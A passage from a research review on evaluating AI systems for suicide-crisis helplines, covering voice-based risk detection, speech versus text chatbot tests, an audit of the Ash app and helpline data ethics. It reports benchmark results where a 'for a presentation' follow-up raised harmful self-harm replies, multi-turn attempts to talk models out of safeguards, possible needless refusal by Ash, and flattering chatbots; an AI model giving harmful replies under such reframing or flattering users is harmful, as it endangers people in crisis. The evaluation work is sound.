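Su and colleagues had a more believable result, but their test was very small, with 273 clips, averaging about six seconds, in which callers talked about suicide. The best program using 50 standard voice measures, mostly taken from research on recorded interviews, had an accuracy of only 0.49. The researchers suggest that telephone quality explains the low accuracy. The hotline's recordings have 8,000 samples per second, which captures nothing above 4,000 hertz. Interview recordings usually have several times as many samples per second.

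They then selected 50 measures from a set of 6,373, and one of four programs reached an accuracy of 0.75. The other three scored between 0.58 and 0.63, while always answering "low risk" would score about 0.62. The published scores imply a test set of about 56 clips, 21 of them high-risk. The best program caught 16 of those 21, but with so few clips its true recall could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

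The two risk groups also differed in age and sex. Callers aged 12 to 18 supplied 43% of the high-risk clips but 26% of the low-risk ones. For male callers, the shares were 47% and 34%. Age and sex both change how a voice sounds, so the program may partly have been detecting teenagers and men. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for age or sex.

Recognising that a caller sounds upset is easier than recognising that they are in danger. The emotion model in Beijing had an F1 of 0.79 on callers who were not in its training data. Wang and colleagues then applied it to 46 other callers, of whom 22 engaged in suicidal behaviour within 12 months. These 22 had more negative segments per call on average than the rest (37 compared with 30), and their emotions changed slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed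 a real difference. Still, most people who ring a crisis line are distressed, so distress alone may not distinguish those who will later engage in suicidal behaviour.

### When a program recognises the speaker

People can be recognised by their voices, which creates a problem for voice studies that text studies mostly avoid. MFCCs, the measures that many risk programs rely on, are also a standard tool for identifying speakers. If clips from one person are in both the training and test sets, a program can recognise that person's voice and repeat the label without learning anything about risk.

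Researchers can easily end up testing a program on the same speakers it was trained on if they divide clips at random instead of dividing people. Suppose each caller supplies ten clips and a random fifth of all clips go into the test set. For any test clip, the chance that none of the caller's other nine clips is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so practically every speaker in the test set is also in the training set.

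In *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded 96 students, half of them with suicidal ideation, each reading the same 16 sentences into a phone. They kept all of a student's recordings in the same fold, so no student's voice appeared in both the training and test data, and they chose their voice measures from the training folds only. The best program had an AUC of 0.81. Differences in wording cannot explain this result, because every student read the same sentences. But the students with ideation were about a year older on average, and reading set sentences aloud is very different from ringing a helpline.

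Lyu and colleagues also cite a hotline model by Ding and co-workers that reached 96% accuracy. Song and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model on the Beijing calls, keeping each caller in one fold, and its accuracy was 68%. The two studies used different calls, and in the second the model had to predict acts over the following year, which is much harder. The drop shows that a score from one hotline may be a poor guide to performance at another, but it does not prove that the first study mixed speakers.

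Leakage can occur even when no speaker appears in both the training and test data. Researchers often try many programs and settings, and if they pick the one that scores best on the test calls, that score will be too high. In nested cross-validation, they avoid this by making all such choices within the training data. Only one of the 29 studies in Marie and colleagues' review that used a classifier used nested cross-validation.

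Testing on a different set of recordings would be more convincing. In a study of mobile phone diaries that Chen and colleagues describe, a model trained on some groups of people and tested on another had an F1 from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the group tested. Some of that range may reflect how common suicidal ideation was in each group, which affects F1.

Outside researchers can rarely check voice studies. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 clinical datasets that contain only speech. Nine are private, and six have fewer than 40 participants. There is good reason to keep recordings of people in crisis private, since removing a name doesn't disguise the voice. A helpline could instead run other teams' programs on its own computers and publish the scores.

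### Adding voice to text on a larger set of calls

The largest of these studies is also the most useful for judging whether voice adds to the words. Song and colleagues used 1,494 calls to the Beijing hotline, half from people who engaged in suicidal behaviour in the following 12 months. They removed the counsellor's speech and gave their model four kinds of information about the caller:

- general features of the speech
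- emotion in the voice
- general features of the text
- signs of distorted thinking in the text, such as all-or-nothing statements

Five earlier models that used only audio had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.71. Flagging every caller would also score 0.67, but it would be right only half the time, while these models were right 67% to 71% of the time. Four models that combined audio and text, including the researchers' own, had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.79, so adding text to audio seems to help. Helplines that already have transcripts need to know whether adding audio to text helps, but the study did not test any model on text alone.

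The closest evidence comes from removing one kind of information at a time. The full model's F1 fell from 0.790 to 0.751 without the features for vocal emotion, and to 0.759 without those for distorted thinking. Song and colleagues write that distorted thinking matters more, but in their own results F1 fell slightly more without vocal emotion.

A loss of about four points is close to what the voice descriptions added in the study of 154 calls. Chance is a less likely explanation here, because the loss is about three times the spread between folds and each fold has nearly 300 calls. But the voice could still look more useful than it is. The researchers seem to have chosen the model's settings by trying several on the same folds, which favours the full version over the reduced ones. They also removed only one kind of voice information and kept the general speech features, which may carry some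 of the words, in every version.

Other evidence is less favourable to the voice. The Hangzhou study by Rao and co-workers found acoustic features of little use compared with the meaning of the text. In the small Beijing test by Chen and colleagues, the best speech model had an F1 of 0.69, below GPT-4's 0.75 from written summaries, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show which approach is better.

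The voice probably adds a little to what current software can get from a transcript, but no study of helpline calls has yet measured how much by comparing text alone with text plus voice on a large set. A small average gain could still matter. For most callers, the voice and the words may agree, so adding the voice changes nothing. The voice would be most useful for the caller who says she is fine while trying not to cry. If such callers make up 2% of a test set, recognising all of them would hardly raise the overall F1.

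To find these callers, researchers could ask one group of counsellors to rate calls from the transcript and another to rate the same calls from the recording, then test software on the calls where the groups disagree. Each call's label would have to come from something other than the caller's answers during the original call, such as a follow-up call the next day.

Voice may also be more informative when software compares a caller's speech with her own earlier calls. People differ greatly in how they normally speak, so a flat voice may be ordinary for a particular caller. Lyu and colleagues describe a study of patients with mood disorders in which a program had an AUC of about 0.62 for telling patients apart by risk, and 0.67 for telling whether the same patient had got worse. The difference is small. To make such comparisons, a helpline would also have to store callers' voices and link their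 calls, which could discourage people who ring because the service is anonymous.

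## Testing models that speak, and services that run on text

A typed test can miss several problems with a chatbot that speaks with people in distress. Its spoken replies may differ in content from its typed ones, which an evaluator can check by running it in voice mode and reading the transcripts. Its tone may not suit its words, so someone has to listen to the replies. It may also fail to respond to how the person sounds, which only a test with spoken input can reveal.

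### A speech model that a user asks to stay in touch

Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-realtime, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks, in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*. They wrote 38 scripts, based on World Health Organization guidelines, about nine conditions, including depression, bereavement and suicide risk. In each script the user speaks seven times. She begins with factual questions, then talks about her family and sleep, and confides that she has told nobody else. In the last turn she asks for something the model should not agree to. Half the scripts end with a request for lasting company, such as "check in on me every day", and half with a request to take over a professional's role, such as "be my therapist".

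A synthetic voice spoke the user's lines. The model went through every script twice, replying once in speech and once in text, which gave 532 replies. Because the input was spoken both times, the comparison shows only what changes when the model replies in speech instead of text.

An LLM judge read the transcripts and found that the model accepted the final request in 22 of the 38 spoken conversations (58%) and 24 of the 38 written ones (63%). The published p-value of 0.73 is consistent with outcomes differing on eight scripts, with the model accepting only in the written version of five and only in the spoken version of three. Each script ran once per mode, and the same model can answer differently on a second attempt, so speech may have had no effect.

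The gap was concentrated in the scripts about self-harm and suicide, where the written version accepted more often. There were only eight of these scripts, and Kim and colleagues report the direction of the difference but not the exact rates. If the difference is real, a text-only test would have made the speaking model look slightly worse than it was.

The voice also changed. The reply to the final request was on average 4.5 seconds shorter, 0.4 words per second faster, 4.7 hertz lower in pitch and 1.5 decibels quieter than the first three replies. All four changes were statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues interpret them as a move away from warmth. But for a voice around 200 hertz, 4.7 hertz is less than half a semitone, and a lower, quieter voice may sound gentler instead of colder. The content of the replies also changed, from giving information to answering a personal request.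 The study has no emotionally neutral conversations ending in an ordinary request, so it cannot show that the user's distress caused the changes in voice.

Two people who test AI systems for harmful behaviour listened to 30 of the conversations and rated the warmth of the model's voice from 0 to 3. Their agreement was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect. In their notes, they found warmth in particular phrases and in later turns, which is hard to reconcile with a voice that grew less warm at the end. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they gave promises of ongoing presence as an example of the highest rating, and that example depends on the words rather than the voice.

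The study used one model, one synthetic user and fixed scripts, so it is more useful as a design for later tests than as evidence about speaking chatbots in general.

There is a little evidence that voice affects chatbot users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised study of people who were not in crisis. Those assigned a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than those assigned a text one, after adjustment for how long they used it. The difference was about 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Adjusting for time weakens the benefit of randomising, because a chatbot's voice may affect how long people talk to it.

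### The same model can give different advice aloud

The clearest evidence that typed tests can mislead comes from *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four chatbots the same account of a quarrel that turned physical and left the speaker injured. Ten people recorded it for the voice apps, and the text apps received it in writing. The table shows how many of 30 replies told the user to seek medical care, and the median length of all replies.

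| Chatbot | Advice in text | Advice in voice | Words in text | Words in voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 388 | 42 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that brevity alone does not explain the missing advice, partly because GPT's spoken and written replies had similar median lengths. But the lengths varied a lot. GPT's spoken replies without the advice had a median of 26 words, while its shortest written reply had 95. Length may explain more of GPT's drop than they suggest.

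A short spoken reply may still be a good one. Fifteen of GPT's spoken replies included a question about whether the user was safe or hurt, compared with only 4 of its written ones, and a counsellor might well ask this before giving advice. The study stopped after one reply, so it does not show whether advice would have followed. It also used only one situation, which was not a suicidal crisis.

An informal test suggests the same for suicide. In *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, the journalist Stephanie Hepburn describes telling ChatGPT that she sometimes had thoughts of not wanting to be here. The typed version immediately gave her the 988 number. The voice version gave no number until she asked why it hadn't, and then offered the Lifeline's old one, which still works but is harder to remember. When she told the voice version that she wanted to end her life, it again gave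 no number. This was one person's test of one version of ChatGPT, but it is easy to repeat.

Evaluators also need to test the app that people use. When Lee and colleagues sent the account through the companies' developer interfaces, none of the 120 replies asked about the user's safety, whereas each voice app asked at least four times in 30. The interfaces and apps ran different model versions, and Claude's interface did not accept audio, so Claude received a transcript with measurements of the voice.

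### Hearing distress and acting on it

A speaking chatbot may recognise that someone sounds upset and still answer as though they didn't. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *VoxSafeBench*, in tests of safety, fairness and privacy. In one task, a speaker asks an ordinary question about a sharp knife, either calmly or in an agitated voice. The leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked directly, and responded suitably when the cues were written out. But they often failed to act on cues they only heard, even after a reminder that the way people speak might matter.

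The design would suit a crisis test. An actor could say "I'm fine, I just wanted to talk" once in a steady voice and once while trying not to cry. The evaluator would give the model both recordings, then a transcript with a note that the speaker is crying, and finally ask the model how the speaker sounds. If the model responds with concern only to the written note, its answer to that last question would show whether it missed the distress in the voice or recognized it but didn't act on it.

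Such a test should also include calm speakers, because audio can mislead a model. *CBT-Audio* (2026), which uses recorded therapy sessions, describes a patient who said in a confident voice that she felt proud. Models given the transcript correctly rated her as calm, while models given the audio overestimated her distress. *EchoMind* (2025) reports that 12 advanced speech models struggled with highly expressive voices, which are common on a crisis line.

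Speech can also make a model worse at ordinary medical questions. Kim and colleagues gave gpt-realtime 500 exam questions in text and in speech. Its accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in speech, and 5.1 points lower when the question began with a remark such as "I'm really scared about this". The difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

### Helplines where nobody speaks

Not every crisis benchmark needs audio, because many people contact helplines in writing. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) reports about 3.8 million contacts with the US helpline for veterans over four years, of which 83% were calls, 10% web chats and 7% text messages. Texts grew fastest, by more than 80%. At the Dutch service 113, chats outnumbered calls by 57,000 to 35,000 in 2018, according to *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*.

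Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, interviewed responders at the veterans' helpline when its text service was five months old. In a text exchange, they couldn't hear the anxiety in a veteran's voice, the pace of his breathing or his choked-back sobs. They also couldn't hear background sounds such as children or pets, which they used on the phone to steer people away from thoughts of suicide. But pauses that would make a call more tense were normal in texts and gave responders time to think. Texters often stopped replying, and responders couldn't tell whether that meant the person was in danger.

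People who text crisis services describe some of the same differences. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a text service. Several valued being able to reread and edit a message before sending it. Some had texted from a bus or a lecture, or from a home where being overheard would have been dangerous. Others found a human voice more comforting, and one described slow, copied-and-pasted replies as dismissive.

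So typed and spoken messages differ in more than sound. A writer can delete a sentence that a caller might have blurted out, and may disclose something she could never say aloud.

Chat users also differ from phone callers. *Information and Communication Technology Use in Suicide Prevention* reports that users of the Dutch chat service were younger than phone callers and more likely to be women and to be in severe crisis. In *Expanding Suicide Crisis Services to Text and Chat*, responders at the veterans' helpline disagreed about whether chatters and callers differed in risk. A benchmark made from phone transcripts, such as PsyCrisisBench, may therefore be a poor guide to a chat service, even though both consist of text.

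### What a tidy chat transcript leaves out

Typed conversations have their own cues, including how long each person takes to reply, how much they write, and whether they leave. Researchers often remove these cues when preparing the data.

In *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) started with 222,005 sessions from Open Up, a text counselling service in Hong Kong, and dropped the 67% with fewer than four exchanges. In *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service*, Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025) kept only chats with at least ten messages from the person seeking help, which left 6,618 of 20,569. Their data included the time of every message, but they analysed only the words.

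If short chats are removed from Open Up's data, a benchmark built from the rest would contain only people who stayed, so it could not show whether a chatbot's first reply drives people away. There are reasons to remove them, since short chats are of little use for studying how mood changes and some visitors never meant to talk.

Even in the longer sessions, people often leave without saying they are going. This happened in 29% of the 6,207 that Fu and colleagues analysed. The odds were nearly ten times as high when the person's messages became more negative and stayed that way as when they became more negative and then recovered. This may mean that people leave when the conversation isn't helping. It may also be partly because recovery usually came in the last two-fifths of a session, which people who leave early never reach.

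In *Hanging in the Balance*, the usual sign that a texter had left was the counsellor's closing message, which might say that they hadn't heard from the texter for a while. The paper removes the last three turns of each conversation so that its forecasting program cannot use the ending. That is right for a forecast, but a benchmark that cut every chat this way would leave out the texter's departure.

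Reply times are informative, but a counsellor may take longer either because the next message matters or because they are talking to someone else. In GAO's survey, 47% of chat responders at the veterans' helpline said they often or always handled two conversations at once. First replies to texts took less than 30 seconds on average when the responder had one conversation, and about a minute when they had more than one. In August 2025 the helpline introduced more precise staffing forecasts, and GAO says responders can now tell a supervisor when they cannot safely take a second conversation. A dataset with timestamps should therefore also record how many conversations the counsellor had open.

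Timing matters for typed chatbots too. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), people exchanged significantly more turns with a chatbot that adjusted the pace of its replies to the conversation than with one that did not, although some would have preferred a quick answer. Most transcripts would not show this difference in pacing.

For now, benchmarks have more reason to include message times and departures than individual keystrokes. *Towards Understanding Emotions for Engaged Mental Health Conversations* (Sim, Fortuno and Choo, 2024) recorded the typing rhythm and corrections of 31 people as they chatted about short videos. Where adding these measures to the text improved emotion recognition, F1 rose by an average of only 0.007. The emotion labels came from people who judged the messages without using the typing data, which gave the text an advantage. The study also excluded people with mental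 health diagnoses.

### Matching the test to the system

A test should contain the channels that the deployed system will have, both for receiving information and for responding.

| System | What its test should contain |
|---|---|
| Software that reads transcripts of finished calls | Speech recognition transcripts with their usual errors |
| Software that listens to calls | Recordings of telephone quality |
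| Software that monitors live chats | Messages with their times, including chats that people abandon |
| A typed chatbot | Typed messages, realistic delays and users who can leave |
| A spoken chatbot | Spoken messages and spoken replies, with silences and interruptions |

By this rule, a text-only test can be adequate for software that will only read transcripts. *MindEval* (2025), a text-only test of mental health chatbots, names speech as a natural next step because therapists learn a lot from a patient's voice. That makes sense for a chatbot that will speak, but a better next step for one that only types would be simulated users who sometimes stop replying.

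The rule does not determine which channels a helpline's software should have. Giving the software call audio, instead of only transcripts, may help too little to justify processing people's voices.

### What an audio test costs

Consent is already difficult with text. Open Up's users agree to research by accepting its terms of service. Lifeline Australia tells people that it may use their data for research, but it cannot ask them individually because they are anonymous. A person in crisis is unlikely to read such terms closely. Consent matters even more for recordings, because a voice can identify the caller.

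Real recordings usually have to stay on a helpline's own computers, which limits the models researchers can test. *Hanging in the Balance* had to use small models for this reason, even with redacted text. Researchers could not test a commercial speech model that runs only on its developer's servers unless the helpline sent the recordings there.

Using actors avoids most of these problems, since they can consent to how researchers will use their voices. Synthetic speech is cheaper, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic user lacked the hesitations and irregular rhythm of a distressed person. Wang and colleagues made a reasonable compromise by using mostly synthetic speech and repeating their main results with human recordings of the same scripts. An actor's crying may still differ from a caller's, so a helpline would also want to test models on a small sample of real calls,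 using its own computers.

A crisis test should vary the speaker's accent, age and sex while keeping the words the same, and check whether the model still asks about suicide and offers the same help. In Kim and colleagues' study, the user was always a woman with a General American accent. *VoxSafeBench* covers English and Chinese, and reports that some models became less fair when a voice rather than a written label conveyed the speaker's background.

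Using several speakers for each script multiplies the time raters spend listening. Kim and colleagues' raters needed roughly 2.5 to 3 hours for 30 conversations, or about five and a half minutes each. At that rate, one rater would need about 35 hours for ten speakers on each of the 38 scripts. A second language would double the time.

More raters may be necessary too. If single ratings agree at only 0.13, the reliability of an average over k raters is roughly:

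reliability = 0.13k / (1 + 0.13(k − 1))

Reaching 0.75 would take about 20 raters. This estimate is rough because the 0.13 comes from two people and 30 conversations, but it suggests that asking listeners for an overall impression of warmth is a poor use of their time. They would probably agree more on narrower questions, such as whether the model talked over the user or sounded cheerful after she mentioned suicide. To separate the effect of the voice from that of the words, researchers could play listeners the same reply spoken in two different ways.

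Speech models could do some of the listening, and *AEQ-Bench* (2026) investigates whether they can judge the empathy of spoken replies. Such a model might base its ratings mainly on the words. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) provides a check in which the model hears the same sentence spoken with two different emotions and chooses the reply that suits each one. A model that picks the same reply both times is not using the tone, and its ratings of a chatbot's voice would be little more useful than ratings of the transcript.

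## Checking tests against real conversations and outcomes

A test that includes every channel a chatbot will use can still poorly predict how the chatbot treats people. Researchers can check test scores against how the system behaves in real use and what happens to the people who use it. A convincing check needs several systems, because researchers can't tell from one system whether higher scores go with better behaviour.

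Most checks only test whether scores agree with experts' ratings. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, automated scores for whole conversations agreed well with one psychiatrist's ratings (0.73, where 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the software rates transcripts much as that psychiatrist would, but not that people who talk to higher-scoring chatbots do better.

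Another approach is to estimate failures in real use from benchmark results instead of measuring them directly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines failure rates from a small benchmark with an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have asked AI for mental health advice, and with assumptions about how often they do so. It estimates that ChatGPT's reply lacks enough empathy or understanding in roughly 100,000 conversations about self-injury. This gives a sense of scale, but it relies on the untested assumption that chatbots fail real teenagers as often as they fail the benchmark.

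### Four benchmarks and one mental health app

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked at both benchmark scores and real conversations. They studied Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, and began by running four published tests on Ash and on general-purpose models:

- Thirty questions related to suicide, from national statistics to dangerous requests, scored by how often the model answers directly.
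- Thirty prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and substance use, scored by how often the reply is potentially harmful. The researchers then followed up each prompt with "This is for a presentation."
- SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests.
- Conversations in which a user tries over several turns to talk the model out of its safeguards.

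Every model scored close to 100% on the last two tests, so those scores could not be used to distinguish between the models. The table gives results from the first two tests.

| Model | Direct answers | Harmful replies on self-harm and suicide | The same, "for a presentation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 11% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19% | 12.5% | 29.6% |
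| Kimi K2 | 27% | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 44.0% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.1 refused or redirected nearly all the unsafe requests in one test but gave potentially harmful replies to 44% of the self-harm prompts in another. Someone who saw only the first result would judge the model very differently from someone who saw only the second.

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the first column is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. When the user reported having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more than any other model. Its low average may reflect sensible caution in some cases and needless avoidance in others.

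### The audit of 20,000 conversations

The researchers then took a random 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot itself can give the user a crisis line, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects risk. The audit was a search for conversations in which both had failed:

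1. An LLM judge read each conversation four times and flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury.
2. The researchers set aside the flagged conversations that the classifier had also caught.
3. Two psychologists reviewed the rest, and a third settled disagreements.
4. Where the psychologists confirmed risk, they checked whether Ash had given crisis resources.

| | September | December | Total |
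|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Neither safeguard worked | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In September, one reading out of four was enough to flag a conversation. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers required three. The drop in flags between the two months therefore does not mean that fewer people were at risk.

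Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3/800, or 0.38%. But 264 of those 800 conversations could not have counted as failures, because the psychologists found no risk in them. The paper defines the failure rate as the share of *confirmed* cases that received no resources, which would be 3/80, or 3.75%. That figure overstates the failure rate of the app as a whole, because the 80 are only the cases that the classifier missed. If all 456 conversations that the classifier flagged involved real risk, the rate would be 3/536, or 0.56%, but nobody reviewed them.

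All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no crisis line until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning resources, though it had given them a week before and did so again three days later. This user left feedback that the urge had gone away.

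Real conversations also contained language a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user devised a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and their intensity. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier detected nothing, but Ash recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources.

### How many cases could the audit have missed?

The psychologists never see a conversation that the judge fails to flag. To estimate how often this happens, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and had clinicians review them without knowing the judge's results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five conversations that contained neither suicidal thoughts nor self-injury.

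There were no failures in 600 conversations. The same 3/n limit as for simulated conversations puts the true failure rate below 3/600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence. (If 0.5% of all conversations were failures, the chance of finding none in 600 would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%.) But only about 1% of the sample contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations could mean failure in about half of those with risk. The results for those conversations alone leave similar uncertainty, since six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 54% to 100%.

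Ash probably does much better than 54%, given that it provided resources in 77 of the 80 cases its classifier missed, but those were all cases the judge had found. The researchers also adjust for cases the judge may have missed. If the judge finds every case, there were 3 failures in the 20,000 conversations, and if it finds only 54%, there were about 5.5 (3/0.54). This adjustment assumes that Ash does as well in the conversations the judge misses as in those it catches, which is doubtful because a hint vague enough for one language model to miss may well be missed by another.

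The classifier's 456 catches and the 80 confirmed misses add up to 2.7% of the 20,000 conversations, yet clinicians found risk in only 1.0% of the random sample. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Either many of the classifier's catches were false alarms or the clinicians who reviewed the sample were stricter about what counted as risk. If 1.0% is right, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations contained risk and the classifier missed 80 of them, or 40%.

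Clinicians would need a larger sample to show that Ash fails in fewer than 5% of the conversations that contain risk. They would have to review about 60 such conversations without finding a failure, which means reading about 6,000 chosen at random. A helpline could use the same method to check software that labels its calls, with much less reading, because far more of its calls involve risk. If one in five did, 300 random calls would include about 60 that involve risk.

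### One product, studied mostly by its maker

The audit covers only Ash, so it cannot show whether the models that did worse on the benchmarks also do worse with real users. Even for Ash, the researchers ran the benchmarks on the bare model, without its classifier or banner, whereas the audit covered the whole app. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends testing a consumer chatbot through the app if the claim is about the app.

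The users in the audit had agreed to share their data for research, and may trust the app more or be less distressed than those who declined. The sample also excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, so it would miss someone who disclosed a crisis, disliked the reply and left.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper describes its three failures openly. But the authors chose a denominator of 800, which makes the results look better, and outsiders can't check the transcripts, which are private for good reason. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of the transcripts on the company's computers.

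More independent work may be coming. In August 2026 Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for outside researchers to build open evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing. The company says the researchers will work fully independently, although it will fund them and give them access to its models.

### Measuring people as well as transcripts

The audit counted the conversation with the user whose urge had gone away as a failure because Ash gave no crisis line. The same rule would count a conversation as a success if the user received the number but felt worse. Researchers have to ask users whether a conversation helped.

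Morrin and colleagues, who argue for judging whole conversations, propose doing so in stages. Right after a short conversation, participants would report how certain they feel about what they discussed, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then find out how participants slept that night, what they did afterwards and whether they took up any support. When a chatbot may have contributed to a mental health crisis, clinicians would file a brief report and invite the patient to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link these to health records showing hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

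Researchers have tried several parts of such a check, mostly with people who were not in crisis. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how certain people were of a view they already leaned towards. A flattering chatbot tended to make them more certain, while an ordinary one tended to make them less so. The experiment also recorded who ended the chat early, a rough measure of the urge to continue. For *MEM-STRESS* (2026), 60 adults at a university discussed a recent source of stress with a chatbot every two days for four weeks, and rated their arousal before and after each chat.

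Other studies have followed people for longer or asked what they did next. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people had 20-minute conversations with a chatbot and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned people to different topics for daily conversations with ChatGPT over 28 days. Participants said before and afterwards whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. This comes close to measuring help-seeking, though people may choose differently in a real crisis.

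*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) shows why such studies need a comparison group. A month after a single session with a chatbot, users' distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points on average, but scores in the control group had fallen by 7.3. Anyone looking only at the chatbot's users would have credited it with the whole drop, though the control group's scores fell by about three quarters as much.

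Transcript donation has been tried on a small scale. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses about 391,000 messages from 19 people, around half of whom had discussed an AI's supposed sentience. Each person contributed more than 20,000 messages on average, far more than any simulated conversation contains. But the study looked at cases where something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often that happens. Only four of the 19 people gave any demographic information.

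Linking conversations to health records seems to be the least tested part. The Beijing hotline's follow-up calls, which asked about later suicide attempts, show that a helpline can trace what happens to callers. But serious outcomes are rare, so a study would have to be large. If 1% of people who use one version of a chatbot go to hospital for self-harm within a year, and 1.5% of those who use another, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measures taken straight after a conversation need far fewer people, which is a good reason to start with them.

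These quicker measures can be ambiguous, however. A strong urge to keep talking is probably a bad sign in someone who has been talking to a chatbot all night, but a good one in a caller who was about to hang up. Before using changes in certainty or arousal to judge a chatbot's safety, researchers would have to show that these changes predict later outcomes.

### Why helpline data are scarce

A helpline usually can't ask callers how they are a month later because, as Mazzer and colleagues explain, most helplines are anonymous and many people make contact only once. Surveys at the end of a contact miss most users. Mazzer and colleagues cite one study in which 33% of chat users completed the survey, and people who felt better may have been more willing to answer. If 90% of those who answered said the chat had helped, the share of all users it helped could be anywhere from 30% (if it helped nobody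 else) to 97% (if it helped everyone else).

Mazzer and colleagues tried to avoid surveys by counting words in Lifeline Australia's chats. From the first third of a chat to the last, words linked to distress fell by 0.79 standard deviations and words linked to suicidality by 0.49. Counting words needs no effort from the user, but these drops are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because shorter messages near the end would also lower a simple count. Words for positive emotion also became slightly less common.

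Helplines that do hold useful data have reason to be careful with it. Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*, describe a pilot in which Crisis Text Line shared anonymised conversations with academic researchers. An outside committee reviewed the researchers' proposals, and their universities' ethics boards had to approve the work. The helpline later shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had created. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used them to develop software that helps customer service agents understand the mood of a chat. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn’t Fully Human*, explains that no data was sold, but the helpline was to receive a share of the profits to fund its free service.

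Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and the helpline ended it three days later after a public outcry. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data. The helpline's chief executive later gave a more favourable account in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025), writing that the helpline never made money from personally identifiable information, that Loris had no access after early 2020, and that the helpline gained nothing financially.

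One of the two main objections was about consent. Texters receive a link to the privacy policy and must accept it to use the service, but boyd admitted she knew no one would read the terms. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, agrees that such a link is not necessarily informed consent, but notes that ethics boards often allow research on anonymised data without it.

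The other objection was to commercial use of the data. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, writes in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that the helpline had once promised never to allow it. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation, had supported the helpline's work on sharing anonymised data with academics, but said that commercial use crossed an ethical line however carefully the messages were processed.

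Several of the largest studies of how crises unfold in text have used the helpline's conversations since the dispute. But losing callers' trust can do more harm than a better benchmark would prevent. In an Australian survey that Neville describes, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology.

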